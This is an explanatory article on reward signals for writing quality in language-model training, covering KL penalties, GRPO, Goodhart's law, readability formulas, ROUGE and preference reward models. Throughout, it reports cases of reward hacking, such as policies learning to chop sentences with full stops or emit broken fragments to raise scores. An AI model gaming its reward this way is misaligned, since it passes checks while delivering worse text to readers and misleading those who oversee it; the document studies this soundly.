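# Rewards for writing quality in language models, and the limits of proxies for style and readability

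## What is a reward for writing, and why is one hard to define?

A reward for writing is a number that scores a piece of text. A training procedure uses this number to make a language model more likely to produce text that scores highly. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a response by drawing one token after another. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text, then refine it in further stages, called post-training, which produce much of a chatbot's manner. Lambert (2025) shows the difference in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, before post-training, gives the name and then continues with fragments of web text about other dates and events.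 Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

When a task has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic or code that must pass a test, the reward can simply be the result of the check. Prose has no answer to check against, so someone who wants a model to write more clearly must first decide how to score its writing. Training will then push the model towards whatever scores highly.

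### How training uses the number

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Each round of training starts with a prompt from a stored set. The policy writes one or more responses, and a scorer gives each response a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that responses with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less probable. The next round samples responses from the updated policy.

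In classical reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions that change its surroundings, and it can receive rewards along the way. With language models, Lambert explains, a whole response usually counts as a single action with a single reward. This is a limitation for writing because a 600-word answer may contain both a good explanation and a tiresome opening line, and if the answer scores well, the update raises the probability of both.

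Training of this kind can also carry a policy a long way from ordinary prose. Lambert mentions models that end up repeating themselves, switching languages or printing strings of special characters. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the model they started with, and the quantity they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

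Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response that the policy $\pi$ writes, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would rarely write.

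Suppose the starting model opens one answer in a hundred with a certain phrase, and the trained policy opens half its answers that way. The divergence from that choice alone is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.16 from the reward. If the scorer gives half a point extra to answers containing the phrase, the average reward rises by about 0.25, which is more than the penalty, so training still favors the habit. The same amount of drift gets the same penalty whether it improves the prose or spoils it.

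The reward enters the update through a comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which in its plainest form is its own reward minus the mean of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Four responses with rewards of 3, 5, 6 and 10 have a mean reward of 6, so their advantages are −3, −1, 0 and 4. The update makes the last response more probable and the first two less probable, and leaves the third unchanged. The original version of GRPO drew 64 responses per question and also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division.

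A scorer that rates every draft two points too high does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the extra points. But if it gives every draft a 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, however poor the drafts are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the same observation about wrong answers in search tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation turns scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.1 into advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and does the same to scores of 2, 2, 9 and 9. An arbitrary difference of a tenth of a point therefore moves the policy as much as a seven-point difference in quality.

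### Accuracy, relevance and clarity

So what should the number measure? People who call a piece of expository writing good usually mean at least that it is true, that it answers the question, and that its reader can follow it. These standards rest on different things, as one sentence is enough to show:

> At an ambient pressure of 80 kilopascals, water boils at about 93 °C.

Its accuracy is a matter of looking it up. A table of boiling points settles it, and the verdict is the same for every reader. (Accuracy is only partly checkable in general: plenty of claims have no table behind them, and a set of true sentences can mislead by what it leaves out.)

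A sentence's relevance depends on what someone asked. If a cook who lives at 2,000 metres asks why her eggs are runny after the usual six minutes, the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" gives her the reason. If she had asked how many minutes to add, the sentence would still be true but wouldn't answer her question.

How clear a sentence is depends on the reader. A physics student can easily follow "At 80 kilopascals, water boils at about 93 °C". A cook in the mountains may not know that 80 kilopascals is roughly the air pressure in her own kitchen, or that her eggs need longer because the boiling water is cooler. An editor could write "Water boils at 93 °C in the mountains", which anyone can follow but which is false of most mountains. The editor could instead keep the sentence accurate and explain air pressure, altitude and how egg white sets, but the cook would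 then have to search a paragraph for a one-line answer. Each revision improves the text by one standard and makes it worse by another. Any single reward must set how much each standard counts, even if it does so by leaving one out.

Rewards for writing have drawn on five kinds of signal. A readability formula computes difficulty from counts such as words per sentence and syllables per word, so it ignores whether the text answers the question or is accurate. An overlap score measures how many words or word sequences a response shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person, although a good answer may share few of them. A preference reward model learns from pairs of responses, typically through the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices, to give a higher score to the response people preferred, so it rewards whatever features influenced their choices. With a rubric, a second language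 model judges whether the response meets each item on a list of written criteria, which covers only the qualities that whoever wrote the list thought to include. A reader test gives the text to people, or to models in their place, and scores how well they answer questions about it. This test comes closest to measuring clarity, but a text can score well by being clear even if what it says is false.

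### Proxies and reward hacking

Each of these signals is a proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for the quality actually wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the shortfall as a gap,

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

where $r^{\star}$ is the true quality, which nobody observes directly, and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy. They trace the gap to compression. Truthfulness, tone and much else go into one number, and very different texts come out with the same value: a sound proof and a fabricated argument may get equal marks. Nothing in the reward then favours the sound proof, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training tends to find it.

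Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Some formal definitions are narrower. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for example, reserves the term for cases where the trained model scores lower on the true reward than the model it started from. If a model learns to write answers that are twice as long and score higher on the proxy but are no better, it has hacked its reward under the broader definition but not the narrower one. The narrower definition is practical because one can test for it by comparing the trained model with its starting point on the same prompts.

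In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that almost no proxy meets this definition when policies can assign any probabilities to responses. The only exceptions are proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards is constant.

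Even a score that ranks every response correctly can fail this test. Suppose three drafts have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and scores of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that produces the worst or the best draft with equal probability averages 1.5 on both measures. If it switches to always producing the middle draft, its score rises to 2 but its quality falls to 1. The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that training takes it. In this example, an optimiser that kept raising the score would reach the best draft, where score and quality are both 3.

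### Goodhart's law, with numbers

The general worry is older than language models. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

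The adage gives no amounts. For those one can take a toy model from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise. Let the score of a response be $S = Q + B$, with quality $Q$ and bias $B$ independent of each other, both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Write 16 responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. (This is best-of-$n$ sampling. It changes no parameters, but it applies the same kind of pressure as training.)

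The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score at 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. To find how much of that is quality, apply the formula that Gao and colleagues prove, which for variables centred on zero reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

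With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so about 1.25 of the 2.5 points gained are quality and the rest is bias that happened to be positive. If the standard deviation of the bias doubles to 2, its variance becomes 4, the fraction falls to one fifth, and the gain in quality drops to about 0.8.

| Standard deviation of bias | Correlation of score with quality | Gain in score, best of 16 | Gain in quality |
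|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The least reliable score shows the largest improvement. Anyone who watched the scores alone would rank the three scorers in exactly the wrong order.

*Embedded Agency* calls this mechanism regressional Goodhart and describes it as the easiest kind to beat, since a Bayesian can discount the score by the known fraction. Discounting corrects the estimate of each response's quality but does much less to improve the choice between responses. If every score is equally noisy, discounting them all leaves their order unchanged, so the same response still ranks first. Choosing better requires a less biased score or some knowledge of which scores to trust less.

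The toy model is too optimistic in that quality never stops rising. With a bias of standard deviation 1, picking the best of 1,000 responses would gain about 2.3 points of quality, against 1.25 for the best of 16. Gao and colleagues point out that quality must always rise with the score under these assumptions, whereas in their experiments it rose and then fell. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy into regions where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training examples, it will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

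The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy between measure and goal is normally distributed, as it is above. When the discrepancy has thick tails, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, harder selection can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated. The paper estimates that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can then be counterproductive, even if the measure correlates with the goal at 0.99. Best of 16 selects the top 6%. So we can tell little about how hard we can safely train against a scorer from its average agreement with human readers, unless we also know how large its errors can be.

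The example is also optimistic in assuming that the bias is independent for each response. Over thousands of training updates, such random bias would push the policy in no consistent direction. Real scorers tend to be biased towards features that a policy can reproduce at will, such as the verbosity, formatting and authoritative tone that Wang and colleagues mention. When a response wins because it is long, the update makes the policy a little more likely to write long responses to later prompts.

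## Can a readability formula or an overlap score serve as the reward?

Readability formulas and overlap scores are based on counting, so they take less compute than other scores for writing and give the same text the same score every time. By 2021, researchers had tried both as training rewards. Their experiments give early evidence of how prose changes when training uses a simple count to make some texts more probable than others.

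### Where the formulas came from

Two readability formulas recur in this work. Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales (2023), in *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?*, give the Flesch Reading Ease score as

$$\mathrm{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. A score above 90 suits an average 11-year-old, 60 to 70 is plain English for readers of 13 to 15, and anything below 30 suits university graduates. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level uses the same two ratios but gives a US school grade, so lower means easier:

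$$\mathrm{FKGL} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

*Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces the formula's history. In his 1943 doctoral dissertation, Rudolf Flesch based a formula on a standard reading test for children in grades 3 to 7, which had 376 passages with eight comprehension questions each. The formula predicted the grade of the children who got at least 75% of a passage's questions right. In 1948 he refitted it to the same test using the two ratios above. *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) then changed the weights to suit the US Navy. Kincaid's team gave 531 sailors at four technical schools a general reading test and 18 passages from training manuals.

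In each case the researchers fitted the formula to texts that competent people had already written. People who write for children tend to choose familiar subjects, explain them in order, and write short sentences. Sentence length can therefore predict difficulty without causing much of it. This may be why two seemingly contradictory claims can both hold. Farajidizaji and colleagues cite a high correlation between Reading Ease and comprehension tests, while Tanprasert and Kauchak write that no one has shown the grade level to affect actual comprehension, despite its heavy use in medical writing. The correlation concerns texts as writers left them, but training changes the text in order to change the score, so a reward depends on whether changing the score affects comprehension.

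An earlier Bell Labs article, *A Study of the Match Between the Stylistic Difficulty of Technical Documents*, warns that readability formulas predict the difficulty that comes from a document's style, but not from its content, organisation or format.

### Lowering the grade with full stops

Take a passage of 40 words and 68 syllables in two sentences:

> Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains because the air pressure is lower, so a visitor who follows a sea-level recipe will take the eggs out before the yolks have set.

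With 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word, the grade level is 7.8 + 20.06 − 15.59, or 12.3. Now add three full stops and the capitals that go with them:

> Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Because the atmosphere there presses less heavily on its surface. A visitor who follows a recipe developed at sea level. Will consequently take the eggs out. Before the yolks have solidified.

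No word has changed, but sentences now average eight words and the grade falls to 7.6. A sensible editor would replace "developed" with "written", "consequently" with "therefore" and "solidified" with "set". This removes six syllables and lowers the original to grade 10.5. The damaging edit therefore lowers the grade by almost five, compared with less than two for the useful edit.

The same three full stops raise Reading Ease from 42.7 to 54.9, which moves the passage from the college band into the band for grades 10 to 12. The two formulas now place the same text at least two grades apart because they weight the ratios differently. One extra syllable per word has the same effect as 30 extra words per sentence on the grade level, and as 83 on Reading Ease. The grade level is therefore easier to improve by splitting sentences. Neither formula depends on word order, so reversing the words in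 every sentence would not change either score. Both formulas give their best possible score to a text of one-syllable words with a full stop after each, which has a grade level of −3.4.

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how far such edits go on real output. They took the output of five systems that simplify sentences from news articles and applied six mechanical edits to between 10% and 100% of the sentences, averaging over 100 random repetitions. They also tracked two overlap scores. BLEU measures how many of a text's sequences of one to four words occur in a human reference. SARI also takes the source sentence into account, and scores what the system added, kept and deleted. The results for one system, Dress-Ls, with every sentence edited, were as follows:

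| Edit to each sentence | Grade level (lower is easier) | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.44 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
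| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

The last edit removes what is often the most informative word in a sentence and splits the rest in two, yet it lowers the text's grade-level score to about preschool level. Much smaller edits can change a ranking. Adding random full stops to a tenth of the sentences lowered Dress-Ls's grade-level score from 5.02 to 4.54, moving it past a rival at 4.78, while its BLEU score fell only from 0.237 to 0.233.

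The SARI column is perhaps more worrying for anyone who hopes to use one score as a check on another. SARI stayed almost constant while the text got much worse. Tanprasert and Kauchak explain that the extra "the" often matches a word in the reference, which offsets the loss from the longer sequences that the edit breaks, and that the scores for kept and deleted words hardly change. BLEU fell, because a stray full stop breaks several longer sequences at once, but it fell by much less than the grade improved.

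A model can learn the same edits during training. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to simplify news paragraphs. When they left fluency out of the reward, a sample output began "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone" and continued in the same way. The model had learned that short phrases with too much punctuation raise the simplicity score.

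### Overlap with a reference text

An overlap score at least compares the response with a reference text that a person wrote. The usual score for summaries is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Researchers usually report F1, which combines the match as a share of the response's length with the match as a share of the reference's length.

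If the reference is "The storm closed the airport for two days", the summary "Bad weather grounded every flight over a 48-hour period" shares no word with it and scores zero on all three. The scrambled sentence "The storm closed the two days for airport" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score and 0.75 on ROUGE-L. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in their survey, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, that many tasks need several references because people can express the same information in many equally good ways, and that a small or poor set of references gives poor evaluation.

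Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L directly as a reward. Their model summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They first trained it with supervised learning to predict each next word of the human summary. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by always taking its most probable next word. The update made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L was higher than the other summary's, and less probable if it was lower.

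A further variant kept the supervised objective running alongside the reward:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ML}}$ is the loss for predicting the human summary word by word, and $\gamma$ was 0.9984. The two losses differ greatly in size and $\gamma$ mostly corrects for this, so a value this close to 1 does not mean the supervised part was nearly switched off. Paulus and colleagues then took 100 articles and showed each summary, with its article, to five people, who rated its readability and relevance from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

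| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Using ROUGE-L as the reward raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points, but readability fell by 2.6 points on a ten-point scale. Relevance also fell, even though the summaries shared more wording with the references. This is reward hacking even in the narrow sense, because readers judged the trained model worse than its starting point. The typical fault was a run of truncated sentences towards the end of a summary. One summary of a Formula 1 report breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and then into single words between full stops. It had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, while the two readable summaries of the same article had 41.6 and 44.0.

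Training on different overlap scores damaged the summaries in different ways. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. A similar length bias was later found in reward models.

The mixed objective made the prose readable again, and readers rated its summaries slightly above the supervised model's for both readability and relevance. Much like the KL penalty, it keeps the policy close to text that people might write while training increases the reward. But it doesn't ensure that summaries are accurate. The mixed model's summary of the same race report includes the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is readable and uses many words from the article but makes no sense. The raters had no separate scale for accuracy.

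The way papers report results could hide all this. The paper's abstract gives a record ROUGE-1 of 41.16 and soon afterwards says that people found "our model" to write better summaries. But the model trained with the reward alone set the record, while people gave the good ratings to the mixed model. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the reward-only scores out of its comparison because of that model's bad readability, as a footnote explains.

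### Adding more scores

Several different scores might be harder to satisfy with bad prose than a single count. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced Dress-Ls, added two terms to a reward based on SARI. The first was the similarity between vector representations of the source and the output, to preserve meaning, and the second was the output's probability under a language model trained on simple sentences, to keep it fluent. According to the paper, SARI alone was unreliable because the references came mostly from automatically matching ordinary Wikipedia sentences with Simple English ones. With a single noisy reference, SARI rewards word sequences that are in the reference only by accident.

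*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with a score for covering the important words and a score for whether the summary follows logically from the text. People preferred its summaries to those of an earlier supervised system for relevance and readability. The human comparison didn't include a model trained on ROUGE alone, so we can't tell from it how much the extra scores contributed.

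*Keep it Simple* is the most carefully defended of these designs. Laban and colleagues had no reference simplifications to train against, so everything depended on the reward. They combined the following parts, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- **Simplicity** has a part for sentences and a part for words. The sentence part compares the drop in grade level with a target drop that the researchers fitted to professional simplifications. The word part does the same with word frequency, so that replacing "vigorous" with the commoner "strong" counts in the text's favour up to a point.
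- **Fluency** also has two parts. One is the text's probability under a fixed language model. The other comes from a classifier that learns to tell the policy's output from authentic paragraphs, and that the researchers retrained during the run, each time 2,000 new examples had accumulated.
- **Salience** tests whether another model can fill in blanks in the original paragraph after reading the simplified one. The blanks cover about 40% of the words.
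- **Guardrails** are pass-or-fail checks. One requires the output to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the original. The other fails any output that contains a named person, place or organisation that the original lacks.

The target drop depends on the starting grade $F$ and is $0.8F - 5.6$ for a paragraph at grade 12 or above. The text describes a score that peaks at this target, but the code listing beside it would give full marks to an unchanged paragraph, so the description is the better guide. The egg passage starts at 12.3, so its target drop is 4.2 grades. The version with three extra full stops drops 4.7 and would score 0.89 out of 1 on the sentence part. A target limits how much reward chopping can bring, but chopping is still the easiest way to reach it.

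Laban and colleagues multiply the component scores, which stops a policy from making up for broken sentences with extra simplicity. Suppose one text scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.6 on all three components. Averaging ranks the first text higher, 0.63 to 0.60, so a policy could make that trade. Multiplying gives the second text the higher reward, 0.22 to 0.08. If a text fails a guardrail, its reward is zero. The researchers also based the guardrail limits on evidence, and 98% of the professional simplifications pass the length check.

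Retraining the classifier addresses a reported problem with the fixed language model, whose flaws the policy can learn to exploit, for example by altering capital letters. With a fixed score, the policy can try to exploit the same weakness any number of times during training. Retraining may change the weaknesses, but the designer must keep doing it as the policy adapts.

The model did well by the standards of 2021. It beat supervised systems by more than 4 SARI points, and in a comprehension test people finished 18% faster on average with its texts than with the originals, with no loss of accuracy. The comprehension result is much better evidence than the SARI score, since random full stops had so little effect on SARI.

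The sample output of the full model still contains small errors that no part of the reward prevents. In simplifying a passage, the model changed 3,000 days on the surface of Mars to "3,000 days of travel". It also replaced "stunning", describing a panorama, with "huge", a more common word with a different meaning. Neither change introduces a new name, so the guardrail allows both. Laban and colleagues chose to check names because new names in generated text were mostly wrong, though they concede that the check also blocks a legitimate change from La Paz to Bolivia. Guardrails like this catch faults that someone has already seen in output, but training can still push the model towards others.

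### Aiming at a level

If a reward keeps rising as text gets easier, it has no sensible stopping point. Making it peak at a chosen level fixes this and lets the reader choose the level. Such a reward was needed in practice because the language models of 2023 were poor at hitting a requested level. Farajidizaji and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite each of 4,724 passages at eight levels of Reading Ease. Its versions were usually in roughly the right order of difficulty, but only 23% fell in the requested band. Copying the source eight times would have scored 12.5%.

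Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, trained a summariser with a bell-shaped reward,

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{r} - \hat{r})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the requested Reading Ease, $\tilde{r}$ the score of the summary and $\sigma$ is 10. A summary exactly on target gets 1. One that misses by 5 points gets 0.88, by 10 points 0.61, by 20 points 0.14 and by 30 points 0.01. Text that is too easy loses as much as text that is too hard. Far from the target the curve is almost flat, so if every attempt misses by 40 points or more, the differences between them are too small to guide training. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this by starting from a model that had already learned, from human summaries and their scores, to respond to a requested level.

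Averaged over requests, the reward cut the gap between requested and measured Reading Ease from 15.1 points to 11.8. They compared this with a method that changes no parameters, called lookahead, which at each step of writing favours the words most likely to lead to the requested score. It is slow, but it brought the gap down to 4.5. Both methods paid for their control elsewhere, most visibly when the request was for the easiest level, a Reading Ease of 90:

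| Method | Measured Reading Ease | ROUGE-L | Factual consistency (FactCC) | Human rating: readability | Human rating: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 67.6 | 35.4 | 0.63 | 33.4 | 21.2 |
| With the bell-shaped reward | 77.8 | 28.6 | 0.58 | 34.7 | 7.9 |
| With lookahead | 83.2 | 30.8 | 0.54 | 30.4 | 16.3 |

FactCC automatically checks whether a summary agrees with its source. For the human ratings, people saw three summaries of the same article and picked the best and the worst. A system like the one used to rank chess players turned those choices into ratings, which start at 25. The ratings shown here have an uncertainty of 2 to 3.5 points.

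The reward raised the formula's score by ten points, but the human readability rating rose by only 1.3, which is within the uncertainty, and informativeness fell from 21.2 to 7.9. Lookahead had the best Reading Ease of the three and the lowest human readability rating, although the difference in ratings is again too small to rely on. For difficult summaries, the reward missed the formula's own target. When the requested score was 30, the average was 43.8, slightly further off than before training. The paper concludes that human ratings confirm the methods work, because they tend to rise with the requested level. For the model trained on the reward, however, readers could barely tell the levels apart, with ratings of 31.1, 29.5 and 30.0 at targets of 70, 50 and 30.

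Ribeiro and colleagues also tried combining the readability reward with a measure of how closely the words of a summary match its source in meaning. For the trained model, factual consistency stayed between 0.64 and 0.65 whatever the mixture. With lookahead, it rose from 0.56 under readability alone to 0.63 when the similarity measure had about two thirds of the weight, but control over readability was somewhat weaker.

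*RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) adopted the same idea for plain-language summaries of biomedical papers, but its printed formula is $1 - \exp(\cdot)$ with the same expression inside. That formula gives zero to a summary exactly on target and approaches 1 as the summary moves away, so a policy that maximised it would learn to write summaries far from the target. It is probably a misprint, since the paper describes the reward as penalising large deviations and cites Ribeiro and colleagues. It is unclear from the results which version was used in training. Compared with the team's own supervised model, the average grade level fell only from 12.84 to 12.70, and a different readability formula, the Coleman-Liau index, got worse. The 20% improvement in readability reported in the abstract matches a comparison with Google's Gemini without the added retrieval and training.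 No readers took part in the evaluation, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Uses that put less weight on the number

The case for readability formulas is that, unlike learned scorers, they take almost no computation and anyone can work out by hand why a score changed. When the egg passage drops to grade 7.6, the two ratios show that only sentence length changed. Tanprasert and Kauchak therefore recommend separately reporting average sentence length, syllables per word, and the share of sentences that a system splits, instead of the combined grade. In their data, these measures showed that a system called Hybrid had cut sentences from 23 words to 12 without splitting any, so it must have been deleting material.

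The formulas can also alert a human editor to possible problems. Kincaid (1980), in *Development and Test of a Computer Readability Editing System (CRES)*, describes a program for Navy manuals that flagged long sentences and uncommon words. The writer could then shorten the sentence, explain the word or leave both alone. An optimiser that receives the same signal as a reward cannot disregard a flag as the writer can, and it makes whatever change raises the score.

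A compromise is to penalise only texts outside a broad range, say grades 7 to 10. If every response in a group falls inside the range, this term has the same value for each, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. Only the other parts of the reward then distinguish the drafts. Adding three full stops could still bring a grade 12.3 draft into the range, so the reward also needs a fluency check. I expect this to do less harm than a reward that peaks at one grade, but none of the experiments above tested it.

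Formulas can also sort training examples instead of serving as the reward. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) had language models answer school questions under many different instructions about audience and sentence length. They labelled each answer with one of six grade bands by combining seven readability formulas, then used ordinary supervised training to make a separate model for each band. The models hit the intended band 35.64 percentage points more often than prompting did, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. The formulas were under much less optimization pressure than they would be as a reward, because no policy was being trained to raise their scores.

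The study also included 208 human participants. In the first of two surveys, 108 people ranked six answers to the same question by difficulty, and their ranking agreed well with the intended one (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the participants in both surveys were adults who had finished high school, most of them university students, so they were judging what a child would understand. One of them gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to an answer for the youngest band about the LLC sublayer, a part of computer networking. The participant wrote that the explanation was clear but that children of that age would struggle with the concept.

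## How well can a model learn what readers prefer?

In several experiments with formulas and overlap scores, the damage to the prose became clear only when people read it. A preference reward model learns directly from readers' choices and can then score any number of new texts without more human input. Its usefulness as a reward depends on how accurately it predicts choices and whose choices it learned from.

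### From choices to scores

Choices between texts are easier to work with than marks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people for marks from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently, and their marks drifted during training as they got used to the model's changing output. Choices avoid both problems but aren't numbers, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices.

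The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each text has a score $r$, and the probability that a reader prefers text A to text B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose two answers explain to the cook why her eggs are runny, and the reward model gives them scores of 1.7 and 1.2. The difference is 0.5, and $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65. The model therefore predicts that readers will choose the first answer 1.65 times as often as the second, or 62% of the time. Scores of 11.7 and 11.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

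The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss for each pair of texts is $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The loss is 0.47 if the reader chooses the answer that scored 1.7, and 0.97 if the reader chooses the other one. Training on each pair changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the choice the reader did not make. That probability is 0.38 when the reader agrees with the model, which widens the gap, and 0.62 when the reader disagrees, which narrows it. These changes balance when 62% of readers choose the answer that scored 1.7.

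The gap therefore depends on how many readers prefer a text, but not on how strongly they prefer it. If 95 readers out of 100 prefer a version without a spelling mistake, the gap is ln(95/5), or 2.9. If 60 out of 100 prefer a version with a worked example, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.4. A policy trained on these scores receives about seven times as much reward for correcting the spelling as for adding the example, even if some readers could not follow the explanation without the example.

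### Two experiments at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human choices in two kinds of task. In the style tasks, the model read a short excerpt from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one in one task and the most vividly descriptive one in the other. (With four options, the formula above has four terms in its denominator.) After training on 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices instead made almost no difference.

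A simple style is evidently easy to learn, and a policy can earn a high score in a narrow way. For example, the constable smiles in all three randomly sampled continuations of a scene at a police station. A programming error also suggested that the reward model had learned its task thoroughly. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. When the error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, the policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, still in natural language, however innocent the excerpt.

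Summaries were harder. After training on 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the source supported every statement in 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries. For a model that had learned from human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so copying was a safe way for the model to earn their preference.

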